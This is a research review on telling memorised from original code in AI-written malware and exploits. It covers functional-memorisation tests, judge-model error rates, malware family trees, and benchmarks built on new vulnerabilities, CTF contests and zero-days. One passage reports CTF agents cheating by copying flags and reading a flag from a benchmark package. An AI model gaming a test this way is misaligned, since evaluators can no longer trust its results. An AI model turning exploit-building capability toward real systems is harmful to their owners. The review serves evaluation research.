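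Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding agent, ran the tests. For each function, it wrote ten inputs, supplied whatever the code needed to run, and replaced outside services with stand-ins. A result counted only if the original function ran on at least eight inputs, and those runs together covered at least 80% of its lines and produced at least two different outcomes. The agent got a usable result for about 90% of functions in most of the datasets. A simpler procedure, in which a language model wrote the inputs and set-up code and had one chance to correct the set-up, produced usable results for 12.8% of functions in the main Python dataset.

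One of the functions sets sales commissions in three Bulgarian cities. The original stores the sales limits and rates together and loops through them. The tested model wrote a chain of conditionals instead, but its rates gave the same result on eight of the ten inputs, just meeting the 0.8 that the first condition requires. The two versions differ on any other city, where the original raises an error and the model's version returns zero. The reference model made up rates for cities in the United States and matched the original on none of the inputs.

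The table gives the scores for this function and two others. One fetches book ratings from a website, and the other solves a programming puzzle by computing hashes, which are short codes derived from longer data. In each cell, the tested model's score comes first and the reference model's second.

| Comparison | Commission rates | Book ratings | Hash puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (BLEU) | 0.26 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.16 |
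| Structure (CodeBLEU) | 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.37 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Embedding (Qwen-8B) | 0.98 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Language model as judge | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.20 |
| Execution | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

Text comparison misses the commission rates, and on the hash puzzle the structural measure can't distinguish a working program from a broken one. Execution also fails in one case. The tested model reproduced the book-ratings function almost word for word, but put a variable name where the original had an access key. That change alone reduced the execution score to zero, so an evaluator who relied only on execution would have missed an obvious copy.

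Text comparison and execution often gave different results. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that execution flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that text comparison flagged did not behave like the original. Meeus and colleagues conclude that a thorough check needs both methods.

### How often it happened, and what the reference model can rule out

Across four open models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions met all three conditions. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model functionally memorised 1.0% to 3.4%, depending on the dataset, and its 7-billion-parameter version 0.7% to 2.8%. The two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, functionally memorised 0.3% to 0.5%. Meeus and colleagues suggest that the older models may score lower partly because they write less working code.

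These shares cover only the 7% to 10% of sampled functions that had enough meaningful logic to qualify. Meeus and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.8 to allow for small differences, such as the unknown city, and concede that there is probably no single correct value. The tested OLMo-3 model scored higher than its reference at every threshold they tried, so the existence of the effect does not depend on their choice.

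The comparison depends on the reference model, which would ideally have trained on exactly the same data as the tested model except for the one function. Retraining a large model for every function would be too expensive, so Meeus and colleagues used earlier checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. For OLMo-3, the reference was a checkpoint from pretraining, and the tested model had trained further on a collection that included the selected functions. For StarCoder, the reference was StarCoderBase, the version from before its extra training on Python.

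The training data added after an earlier checkpoint includes more than the function being checked, and it may have made the tested model a better programmer. In that case, some of the apparent memorisation is improved skill. Meeus and colleagues tried to limit this effect by withholding any description of the task and selecting distinctive functions.

The paper's examples vary in how well they withstand this objection. A model wouldn't learn the commission rates in Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv by getting better at programming. But another example limits how many requests a program accepts, using a standard method called a leaky bucket. The tested model got the method right and the reference model got it wrong, as one might expect if the later model were simply more competent. A malware evaluator would have to make the same distinction between a standard technique and an arbitrary detail that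 nobody would reinvent.

In the main Python dataset, functions whose logic the model reproduced in different text had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning, compared with 14 for functions it reproduced in neither text nor logic. The model may have learned such logic from dozens of versions rather than from the one under test. This would still be recall of a kind, since the training data contained the solution many times, but removing a single copy might have changed nothing. The same may be true of a famous worm whose source code many people have rewritten.

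### Why the raw match rate misleads

A reference model gives a baseline for judging a tested model's match rate. In a sample of 5,000 functions from one Python dataset, the tested model produced about 80 near-verbatim matches (1.6%) and its reference model produced about 60 (1.2%).

The reference model had not trained on this dataset, yet it produced about 60 near-verbatim matches. Without that comparison, an evaluator might conclude that the tested model had memorised 80 functions from the dataset.

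Subtracting one rate from the other gives 0.4%, or 20 functions. Meeus and colleagues instead counted the functions that only the tested model matched, and arrived at 0.5%, or about 25. If 25 of the tested model's 80 matches were its alone, the two models had 55 in common, and the reference model had another 5 that the tested model missed. Subtraction lets those 5 cancel out 5 of the 25:

$$80 - 60 = (55 + 25) - (55 + 5) = 25 - 5 = 20$$

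The published percentages are rounded, and rounding alone could explain a gap this small. Subtracting the reference model's percentage from the tested model's gives the share of functions that only the tested model matches, but only if the reference model never matches a function that the tested model misses. Subtraction also doesn't identify those functions, and an evaluator with one particular worm needs to know which they are.

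Even the direct count may be too low, since both models could have memorised some of the 55 shared matches from earlier training data. A match that disappears in this comparison therefore does not prove that the model worked out the answer itself.

### How far to trust a language model as judge

Because execution takes minutes per function, Meeus and colleagues tested whether a faster method could replace it. They used 4,510 pairs from the same dataset, each an original function and the tested model's version of it. They treated the execution results as the truth, by which 89 pairs (1.97%) matched. They then set every method so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the pairs that didn't match.

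At that setting, the text measures found 26% to 29% of the true matches, the structural measures 27% to 34%, and the embeddings 27% to 30%. The language models found 37% to 68%, depending on the model and the prompt. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with a prompt that Meeus and colleagues had written themselves.

A judge that finds 68% of matches and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest sounds reliable. Whether an evaluator can believe one of its alarms also depends on how many of the pairs truly match. If that share is $\pi$, the share of alarms that are right is

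$$\frac{0.68\,\pi}{0.68\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table works this out for 10,000 pairs. The shares of true matches in the first column are assumptions for illustration, not measurements.

| Assumed share of true matches | Matches flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 41% |
| 10% | 680 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 88% |

If true matches are rare, most alarms are false, even though the judge is as good as before. With the 1.97% that Meeus and colleagues measured, about 58% of the alarms would be correct.

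The share of true matches depends on how the evaluator chose the pairs. It is probably fairly high if the evaluator compares a model's program with one worm it already resembles, but not if the evaluator compares it with every known malicious program. If the 1% error rate held, checking one program against the 6,032 in the collection by Li and colleagues would produce about 60 false alarms. The actual number may be lower, because unrelated programs are easier to tell apart than two functions that begin with the same line.

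The 68% is uncertain because it rests on only 89 true matches, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 78%. It also comes from the dataset on which the judges did best. On the other five datasets, Meeus and colleagues report results only for judges that use an open Llama model. The best of these found 60% of the matches on the first dataset but only 26% to 41% on the others. If a judge found 30% of the matches, and true matches made up an assumed 1% of cases, fewer than one in four of its alarms would be correct.

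Even a correct alarm shows only that two programs behave alike. An evaluator still has to know what the reference model wrote before calling the match functional memorisation.

### Malware and closed models

Meeus and colleagues worked with ordinary functions of 10 to 50 lines. The malicious programs that Li and colleagues collected average 5,721 lines, and a worm's behaviour depends on how its functions work together and on the other machines it reaches. Comparing one function at a time may find a borrowed component without showing where the whole program's design came from. The rates for ordinary code may not hold for malware either, for the same reasons that verbatim extraction rates don't.

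The models in the study were also open, and the researchers had them continue a piece of code. Most people use models that follow instructions, and Meeus and colleagues do not settle how an evaluator should prompt such a model to test its memory. An instruction that describes the worm in detail would raise the same problem as the malicious scripts, since a competent model could match the behaviour by following the description, without remembering the code.

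Outside evaluators of a closed model usually have no reference model, because they can access only the finished product, even if the developer has kept earlier checkpoints. Another company's model is a poor substitute. If it fails to reproduce the worm's logic, it may just be worse at programming. If it succeeds, the logic may be easy to arrive at, or both companies may have trained their models on the worm.

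## Using malware family trees to judge whether output is derivative

An evaluator with no reference model for a closed code model can still ask where the model's worm would fit among known malware. Security researchers have drawn family trees of malware since the 1990s, in a field called lineage analysis. A clone detector compares two programs at a time, whereas a family tree arranges hundreds or thousands by how closely they seem to be related. If the model's worm sits close to a group of older worms, it may be derivative, but researchers did not design the trees to show whether the model memorised any of those worms.

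### What the trees are for

Karim, Walenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Malware Phylogeny Generation using Permutations of Code*, hoped that trees would help analysts see which known samples (individual malicious files) an unfamiliar one resembled. They also hoped the branches would help antivirus companies agree on names, which remained inconsistent despite a common scheme from 1991. Jang, Woo and Brumley (2013), in *Towards Automatic Software Lineage Inference*, list further uses for a program's family history, which can suggest who wrote the program, help analysts decide which samples to study first, and show which later programs may have inherited a vulnerability.

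In all these uses, the analyst already believes that the programs are related and wants to know how. Karim and colleagues argue that a tree need not match the true history, because a coincidental resemblance can still help someone understand a new sample. But such a resemblance would mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether a model copied a worm.

To build a tree, researchers first reduce each sample to countable or measurable features. They use these to calculate a distance between every pair of samples, then apply a rule that joins close samples into groups and groups into larger groups. Karim and colleagues used short sequences of code as features. They gave less weight to sequences that occur in many programs, and they ignored the order of items within a sequence because malware authors often rearrange code.

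Unrelated programs share many short sequences by chance. Karim and colleagues describe earlier work by Goldberg and colleagues, who compared 20-byte sequences and assumed that any sequence that long had been invented only once, so two programs that share one must be related. Any argument from shared code to shared ancestry needs some version of this assumption, and the argument fails if both programs include the same public library.

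A tree also gives each program only one parent. Karim and colleagues knew from comments in published malware that some authors had drawn on several earlier programs. To show that, researchers need a graph that allows a program more than one parent.

### From trees to version histories

Similarity alone doesn't show which of two programs came first. Jang and colleagues' iLine system tries to infer the order from the programs themselves. It starts with the smallest and simplest one, because software tends to grow, and then repeatedly adds the program that differs least from those already placed. If a program also contains features from elsewhere in the graph, iLine can give it a second parent.

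Jang and colleagues tested iLine on programs with known histories. For software whose development had branched and merged, they checked how often it correctly identified which of two programs was the ancestor, or that neither was. It was right for an average of 84% of pairs of harmless programs and 72% of pairs of malware samples, though the malware figure comes from only 30 samples in two families. When the researchers supplied the true dates, accuracy in those families rose to between 86% and 92%, so uncertainty about dates had caused much of the error. Where each version had followed the last, mean accuracy was 95.8% for harmless programs and 97.8% for malware.

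A wrong starting point can also greatly reduce accuracy. When iLine chose the wrong first version of FileZilla, a file-transfer program, its accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 99.8% with the right one.

In another test, Jang and colleagues mixed versions of seven different programs, as an analyst might do by mistake. iLine put them all, including a text editor and a mail server, into a single line of descent. Versions of the same program stayed together, but the order alone didn't show where one program ended and the next began. An analyst could have found those boundaries from the distances, measured on a scale from 0 for identical features to 1 for none in common. The distances between programs were 0.9 to 0.95, while the larger distances within a program were 0.28 to 0.66.

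iLine uses one procedure for straight-line histories and another for branching ones, so its user has to know how the authors worked. Analysts of real malware rarely know this. Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, removed the requirement with a single procedure that represents each sample by its set of functions. To recognise a function, it assigns a prime number to each type of instruction and multiplies the numbers together, so that reordering the instructions doesn't change the result. Samples with exactly the same functions count as one version. This reduced 7,793 malware samples from ten families to 293 versions.

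On 13 open-source programs, the new procedure averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 84% and 93% for the two iLine procedures, which Ul Haq and colleagues had to reconstruct. Only one of the programs, the text editor Notepad++, had a branching history, and on it the new procedure scored 64% while iLine's branching procedure scored 76%. The high average therefore comes mostly from programs in which each version followed the last, and it is a poor guide to accuracy on programs that combine code from several sources. Ul Haq and colleagues could not measure accuracy on the ten malware families because nobody knew their true histories.

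Their procedure has one advantage for judging whether a program is new. It deletes any link between versions that share no function, so a version can end up without a parent. The malware family IRCbot, for example, has 11 versions but only four links, so at least seven versions have no parent. Those versions weren't necessarily written from scratch. Malware authors usually pack their programs, compressing or encrypting the code to hide it. In a test on harmless packed programs, the researchers' tools recovered an average of 69% of the original functions, so a missing link may only mean that the tools missed the shared code.

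### How MalTree arranges 103,883 samples

Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026), in *MalTree*, built trees on a much larger scale, from 103,883 samples in 538 families, dated 2010 to 2023. To get past packing, they ran the samples in virtual machines and analysed what appeared in memory. They used three kinds of features:

- Structural features include byte patterns, text strings, sequences of instructions and the names of functions that the program calls or offers to others.
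- Behavioural features record what the program did when it ran, such as the files it opened and the network connections it made.
- Image features come from turning the bytes in memory into coloured pixels and running an image-recognition network on the picture.

A neural network then combined these features into 1,000 numbers per sample. Amalan and colleagues trained it to predict each sample's family, using labels that antivirus companies mostly agreed on. The distances between samples therefore partly reflect which families those companies recognise.

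The team compared two rules for building a tree. UPGMA (the unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean) starts with each sample in a group of its own and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. The distance between groups $C_i$ and $C_j$ is the average over all pairs with one sample from each:

$$d(C_i, C_j) = \frac{1}{|C_i|\,|C_j|} \sum_{p \in C_i} \sum_{q \in C_j} D_{pq}$$

Here $D_{pq}$ is the distance between samples *p* and *q*, and $|C_i|$ is the number of samples in the group. The height of each join is half the distance between the two groups. UPGMA assumes that all lineages change at the same speed, but Amalan and colleagues found that some malware families changed more than ten times as fast as others.

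Neighbor-joining doesn't need the assumption. At each step, it joins the pair with the lowest value of

$$Q_{ij} = (r-2)\,D_{ij} - \sum_{k} D_{ik} - \sum_{k} D_{jk}$$

where *r* is the number of samples or groups still to be joined. The two sums are each member's total distance from everything else. Subtracting them allows a program that has changed quickly to join its nearest relative, even if it is now far from all the others. The resulting tree has no root, so the researcher has to choose where it begins.

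### A tree of four programs

Take four programs, A to D. The distance between A and B is 2, C is 6 from each of them, and D is 10 from all the others. UPGMA joins them in three steps:

1. A and B are closest, so they join at a height of 1, which is half of 2.
2. C's average distance from A and B is (6 + 6) / 2 = 6, so it joins them at a height of 3.
3. D's average distance from the other three is (10 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 10, so it joins at a height of 5.

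```
A ──┐
    ├──────┐
B ──┘      │
           ├──────┐
C ─────────┘      │
                  ├──
D ────────────────┘
    1      3      5
```

If D were 1,000 from the others instead of 10, it would join at a height of 500, and the tree would have the same shape. Neighbor-joining gives a similar result. A–B and C–D tie for the lowest *Q*, at −32, and joining either pair first produces the same tree, with D on a branch of length 7. If D were 1,000 from the others, that branch would be 997 long.

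Both rules attach D to the rest of the tree however distant it is, even if it is a calculator program or a worm unlike any that came before. A tree alone therefore can't show that D is novel. An evaluator can decide that D is too distant to be a relative, but neither rule sets that limit. Amalan and colleagues describe the lack of a principled limit as an unsolved problem.

### What the dates confirm

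Amalan and colleagues had no true family history to compare with their tree, so they used each sample's first submission date on VirusTotal. They compared siblings, samples that share an immediate parent in the tree, and assumed that the one with the shorter branch had changed less and so had appeared earlier. When they used neighbor-joining and rooted the tree at the oldest sample, this order matched the dates for 87.1% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. An arbitrary root gave 81.1%, so most of the agreement didn't depend on using a date to choose the root.

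UPGMA scored 86.0%, which is hard to interpret because its branch lengths should give no indication of which of two siblings came first. Any two siblings in a UPGMA tree are equally far below the point where they join, as A and B are in the four-program tree, both at a distance of 1. With months instead of years, UPGMA's score fell to 56.9%, while neighbor-joining still scored 85.3%.

The neighbor-joining result is good evidence that branch lengths carry some information about time among close relatives. It is much weaker evidence for links between distant families, because two unrelated programs can easily be in the right chronological order. A program written by a model would pose a further problem, because its creation date doesn't show how old the code it may have drawn on is.

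### When a close link means common ancestry

Links between families are easier to judge where other researchers have documented the history. Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected devices, is a good test because its source code leaked and many people built on it. Amalan and colleagues found links between Mirai and five families that published reports also connect with it. For four of these families, they also compared the names of the functions each program calls or offers. In the table, a lower distance means a closer link in the tree, and an overlap of 1 means identical sets of names.

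| Family | Distance in the tree | Overlap in function names with Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| Bashlite | 9.6 | 0.58 |
| Okiru | 10.0 | 0.82 |
| MooBot | 14.3 | 0.04 |
| Gafgyt | 17.1 | 0.07 |

Amalan and colleagues treat the overlap as independent confirmation, although the tree was itself built partly from function names. The low figures for MooBot and Gafgyt come largely from differences in how their authors compiled them. Compiling, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, can add hundreds of library functions. When the researchers looked only at 37 functions characteristic of Mirai, they found 14 of them in MooBot under exactly the same names, including the whole framework for launching attacks. These matches are strong evidence of copying that was not apparent from the overall score.

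The tree can also get the direction of descent wrong. It shows Bashlite as a descendant of Mirai, but in the documented history that Amalan and colleagues cite, Mirai's developers borrowed Bashlite's component for finding new victims.

Other links are misleading. A family of programs that steal login credentials for the chat service Discord had 22 links, because it reads files and sends data over the web, as much malware does. Its distance from one ransomware family was 4.5, less than half the distance between Mirai and Bashlite. TrickBot, which began as a Windows program for stealing banking details, has no known connection with Mirai. Yet the tree puts it closer to Mirai than MooBot is, at a distance of 13.4, even though MooBot contains Mirai's code, so no single distance limit could accept MooBot and reject TrickBot.

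Some links reflected how criminals distributed the programs. SmokeLoader installs other malware, and it had delivered five of the families near it in the tree. Amalan and colleagues attribute this closeness to shared packing and evasion methods and similar infrastructure. The tree also failed to group several programs from the gang behind the Conti ransomware because they did different jobs, even though they shared authors and code. An evaluator who found a model's program next to a known family would have to rule out a shared purpose before concluding that the program was derived from that family.

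### Tracing functions through source code

With source code, researchers can see which parts of a program someone reused. Li and colleagues split the C and C++ programs in their collection, and in an older one by Calleja and colleagues, into functions. They matched the functions with Deckard and used the programs' dates to decide who had copied from whom. A program's parent is the earlier program that supplied most of its reused code.

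One of these histories connects 13 programs dated from 1997 to 2025. Kernelhub-master, a project in the middle of this history, shares at least five identically named functions with its parent. Two other GitHub users later republished Kernelhub-master under its original name, so there is little doubt about that part of the history. Antivirus labels would not have revealed the connection, since only three of the 13 programs had a label for their type of malware.

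Another history traces functions from XOR-USB, a 2009 worm, into programs from 2010, 2016 and 2021. Li and colleagues report that several 2016 botnets reused its function `WinMainCRTStartup`. The shared name is weak evidence on its own, because Microsoft's development tools use it by default for a Windows program's entry point. Matching the structure of the code helps, but Deckard, which does this, often reports false matches.

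Shared mistakes are more persuasive evidence of copying than similar code, because a job may require two programmers to write similar code but doesn't require them to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues found a particular programming error in 13 (65%) of the 20 programs that had reused the most code from the MyDoom worm, compared with 7.1% of all the C and C++ programs in the collection. Half of the 20 had a second error alongside it, compared with 6.0% of the whole collection. Both errors are common types, however, so finding one of them in a model's output would not point to MyDoom in particular.

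### What a tree could show about a model's code

No published study appears to have placed a code model's output in a malware family tree. The closest is *The Infinite Mutation Engine* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much one model's programs for the same task differed from each other but did not compare them with known families. *LCC-LLM* (2026) addresses the reverse problem by using language models to help analysts attribute malware. Any argument that applies family trees to model output therefore extrapolates from results on programs that people wrote.

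The argument for using a tree is that some shared details are very unlikely to arise independently. If a model's worm contained the 14 Mirai functions found in MooBot, under the same names, nobody would attribute the match to chance. Comparing the worm with a whole family could also narrow down the source if a shared detail occurs in only one late branch. A detail found throughout the family could have come from any member.

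Public source code strengthens this argument. *Phylogenetic Comparisons of Malware* (Walenstein, Hayes and Lakhotia, 2007) names the Bagle worm and the Agobot bot as programs whose published code turned up in other families. Such programs have many documented relatives, so the families that researchers can trace best may also be the ones a model is most likely to repeat.

However, programs that include the same libraries or do the same job can look related without sharing an ancestor. A tree can easily turn such similarities into close relationships, as the Discord programs show. Code models may make this problem worse, because they learn common conventions from very large amounts of code and tend to write the most predictable version.

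The catalogue of known malware is also incomplete. Li and colleagues collected only from GitHub, though malware authors also share code on underground forums, and MalTree's samples end in 2023. If a model reproduced a memorised program that was missing from the catalogue, its output would look new if the catalogue held no close relative. If the catalogue did hold a relative of the missing program, an evaluator might conclude that the model had copied that relative, even if it was never in the training data.

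Errors in the labels can cause errors in the tree. Amalan and colleagues concede that the antivirus labels they used to train their network contain errors, which may also have affected the distances. The method of Ul Haq and colleagues also depends on labels because it starts from samples that supposedly belong to one family, so an evaluator with a program of unknown origin would have to choose a family before using the method. Function-level histories avoid this problem because the matching doesn't use family names.

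Short programs are also harder to place in a family tree. The programs in the collection by Li and colleagues average thousands of lines, but a code model often writes a short script. A 20-line script may consist almost entirely of standard commands, leaving little to distinguish one possible ancestor from another. Ul Haq and colleagues ignore functions of one or two instructions because these cause false matches, and a similar rule for scripts would leave some with nothing to compare. MalTree accepts only compiled programs, and compiling a model's source code would add features that come from the compiler.

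Rewriting causes the opposite error. If a model reproduces the logic of a known worm in different text, the compiled functions will probably contain different instructions, and the method of Ul Haq and colleagues will treat them as new. The model's version could then have no parent in the tree even though the model had recalled the whole design. Behavioural features might still reveal the resemblance, but they also group programs that merely do the same job. A tree therefore cannot easily separate functional memorisation from an independent solution, and it has no equivalent of the reference model that Meeus and colleagues used to do so.

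Even a confirmed ancestor would not show that the model had memorised anything. The user may have pasted old code into the prompt, or an agent may have found it online while working. Human authors routinely build on old code without memorising it. *Exploiting Similarity Between Variants to Defeat Malware* (Walenstein, Venable and colleagues, 2007) observed that many malicious programs are earlier ones with minor changes.

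A derivative program can also contain new work. MooBot's developers copied Mirai's attack framework and added their own attack methods. If a code model did the same, a family tree could identify the part that came from Mirai, but it couldn't show how difficult the additions were.

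## Testing on problems that cannot have been memorised

An evaluator who can't trace the source of a model's worm can test the model on a different problem that has no published solution. If no solution existed when the developer collected the training data, the model can't have solved the problem by recalling one. The evaluator doesn't need a reference model or a catalogue of known malware. But the test measures the model's general ability and doesn't show whether it copied the worm.

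To test models on problems they cannot have memorised, researchers have used vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's knowledge cut-off, problems from live security contests, and zero-days. Their results disagree, partly because new problems differ from old ones in ways other than age.

### GPT-4 and 15 known vulnerabilities

An early dispute shows why the choice of problem matters. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and other models on 15 one-day (N-day) vulnerabilities. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the CVE description and one (7%) without it. GPT-3.5, several open-source models and two vulnerability scanners exploited none.

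GPT-4 may only have reused exploits that were already public. *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) rejects the paper's conclusions and notes that the 15 vulnerabilities were public and mostly of common types found in web software. According to ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*, the agents could also browse the web and use search results, so GPT-4 may have looked up what it hadn't memorised. With that access, testing on vulnerabilities newer than the model would not have ruled out copying, because the agent could have found a newly published exploit online.

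Public exploits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The other models failed on every vulnerability, so turning public information into a working attack evidently took some ability. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in newer agents. In its tests on known CVEs, about 57% of runs identified the right CVE but failed to build a working attack on it.

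The drop from 87% to 7% is also hard to interpret, because the experiment can't separate two explanations. The description may have helped GPT-4 recall or look up a published exploit, or it may just have meant that the model didn't have to find the flaw itself.

A model may recall an old vulnerability even when the test withholds its description. *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces the abstract of a later study in which teams of agents exploited "zero-days", defined there as vulnerabilities "unknown to the agent ahead of time". This is looser than the usual definition, because the model could have trained on a public description of a vulnerability that the test didn't mention.

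### Comparing older and newer vulnerabilities

A stricter test compares a model's results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training cut-off. If the model depends on memory, it should do worse on the newer ones.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The benchmark consists of 12 simulated web systems with 208 public CVEs and 83 other weaknesses that were either undisclosed or had no CVE number. For each model, the paper compared results on CVEs from before the model's training cut-off with results on all the other weaknesses. It found no consistent advantage on the older CVEs.

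The table gives the average scores of the nine models, calculated from the published figures for each model. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Stage of the test | Older CVEs | Newer or unlisted weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Listing possible weaknesses | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Ruling out those that don't apply | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Choosing what to attack next | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Writing exploits that work | 0.04 | 0.53 |
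| Repairing faulty exploits | 0.51 | 0.72 |

The advantage is inconsistent only because large differences on the two tasks point in opposite directions. All nine models were better at listing the older weaknesses but worse at writing exploits for them. If the models had relied on memorised exploits, the older CVEs should have been easier to exploit.

The groups also differ in more than age. The second one mixes recent CVEs with problems such as weak passwords and configuration mistakes. For Qwen-Plus, the model with the latest cut-off, only 11 of the 94 entries in that group were CVEs disclosed after the cut-off. A weak password may be easy to exploit. Weaknesses without a CVE number are also harder to look up, because people describe them in scattered blog posts and forum threads. That matters because the models had to plan searches in the listing stage. These differences could produce the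 pattern in the table even if no model had memorised anything.

The team also gave the models the details of each vulnerability wherever a task required them, so a model that had never seen an older CVE had much the same information as one that had seen it. This makes the benchmark less sensitive to memory, and the result is therefore weak evidence about tests that withhold those details.

A second benchmark shows how few new vulnerabilities may be available. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents KEX-bench, built from 40 known vulnerabilities (CVEs) in the Linux and Windows kernels, the core programs of those operating systems. Only three of the CVEs appeared after the cut-off of at least one model with a documented cut-off, and for most of those models there was only one. Most of the tests on these three were on Windows, where agents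 rarely succeeded on any vulnerability, old or new. The team therefore did not report separate success rates for before and after the cut-off.

Even a perfect score on three vulnerabilities would have meant little. If a model succeeds at all *n* tasks in a sample, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is

$$L = 0.025^{1/n}$$

With three tasks, *L* is 29%, so a model that solved all three might still fail the majority of similar tasks. Agents' results also vary from run to run. In KEX-bench, one agent solved between 8 and 13 of the same 25 Linux tasks in each of five runs. A difference of that size between older and newer vulnerabilities could be due to chance.

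KEX-bench limits copying by setting a new target for each run, such as a random value that the agent has to write to a certain place in memory. An exploit made for an earlier run therefore fails, which Jang and colleagues confirmed by replaying old solutions six times without success. A model can still use what it remembers about the vulnerability, and the team says its tests are not free of contamination.

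They also measured how much published code helps. Each agent tried every task with and without a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates the flaw. The success rate was 7.5% without it and 22.8% with it, over 495 attempts in each case. Even with the proof of concept, more than three-quarters of the attempts failed. Having seen such code in training presumably helps no more than having it available during the task.

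The clearest success on problems from after the cut-off comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that control money. All 12 attacks were reported after 1 January 2026, the latest cut-off of any model in the test. Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to find and exploit a vulnerability in every contract, working in simulation with up to eight trials per contract.

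A score of twelve out of twelve puts *L* at 74%, which is strong evidence that the model could attack contracts of this kind without having memorised the answers. It is weaker evidence that the model had not memorised the techniques, because a contract attacked in 2026 may contain a mistake that attackers had exploited many times before. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it published the problems and the test software, so others can repeat the experiment, though they will need new contracts for models with later training cut-offs.

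### Live competitions

Security contests offer a steadier supply of new problems. Organisers keep the challenges secret until the contest begins, so models normally can't have trained on the solutions. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five live capture-the-flag (CTF) contests in 2025 and compared the results with those on NYU CTF Bench, a reused collection of challenges from 2017 to 2023. They ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent systems each, with up to three attempts at each challenge.

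On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. All six combinations of model and agent system did better on the old ones. Solutions to many of the old challenges had been public for years before the models' cut-offs, so contamination is a plausible explanation for the gap.

The live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues checked this using the weights that the website CTFtime assigns to contests, and found the two sets broadly comparable. But each weight covers a whole contest, so it is only a rough guide to how hard any one challenge is. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination. They also couldn't repeat a live contest to see how much the results varied.

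The three models ranked in the same order on old and live challenges. A contaminated benchmark may therefore still rank models correctly, even if it exaggerates their abilities. But with only three models, the two rankings would agree by chance one time in six.

To isolate the effect of memory, the team reran one agent system on the old challenges with instructions to ignore any prior knowledge of them. With two of the models, solutions fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the original success came from contamination.

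That conclusion is doubtful. Nobody has shown that a model can ignore its training on request, and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using general security knowledge. The drop could also be due to chance. Assuming the two sets of attempts are independent samples, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the instruction had no effect.

The evidence on web search is much more direct. When the researchers gave the same agent system a search tool, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or 62 more solutions across the three models and 180 challenges. In the logs, the researchers found 71 attempts to cheat, 63 by copying a flag and 8 by following a published solution. In one, the agent installed a software package made for the benchmark and read the flag from it. If most of the attempts succeeded, cheating could account for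 nearly all of the improvement.

If a model looks up an answer during a test, the result is contaminated even though the model didn't recall the answer from memory. Removing web access prevents this but can make the test less realistic, because human contestants routinely search for similar problems and techniques, which is not considered cheating.

### Anthropic's case for zero-days

In April 2026, Anthropic focused its evaluation of Mythos Preview on zero-days. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had nearly exhausted existing benchmarks, and that tests on known vulnerabilities made it hard to tell new capabilities from remembered solutions. For a few Linux flaws, for example, Mythos Preview had cited published walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues argued that the discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine".

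The model also could not look up the answer, because it worked in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. The container held a program and its source code. After the initial request, the model found almost all the vulnerabilities without human help.

Anthropic then had to show that the vulnerabilities were real. Many were errors in how a program handles memory, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. The company also hired security contractors to check reports by hand. In 89% of 198 reports, the contractors gave the vulnerability the same severity rating as the model had, and in 98% the ratings were within one level of each other.

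These figures are good evidence that the model could judge how serious a bug was. They are less useful for estimating its accuracy on the thousands of other reports, because Anthropic sent the most severe bugs to the contractors first. They also don't measure whether the bugs were new. The best evidence that they were new is that they were still in the software. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and the maintainers would presumably have fixed it if they had known about it.

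Outsiders could check little of this in April, when most of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and therefore secret. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of the reports for some of them. The hashes do not reveal what the reports contain, but once Anthropic releases the reports, anyone can use the hashes to confirm that they existed in April and have not been altered since.

A count of zero-days is also not a success rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the model missed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced the 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings. A developer can raise the count by paying for more runs or searching more programs, so two models' counts are comparable only if the models had similar budgets and targets.

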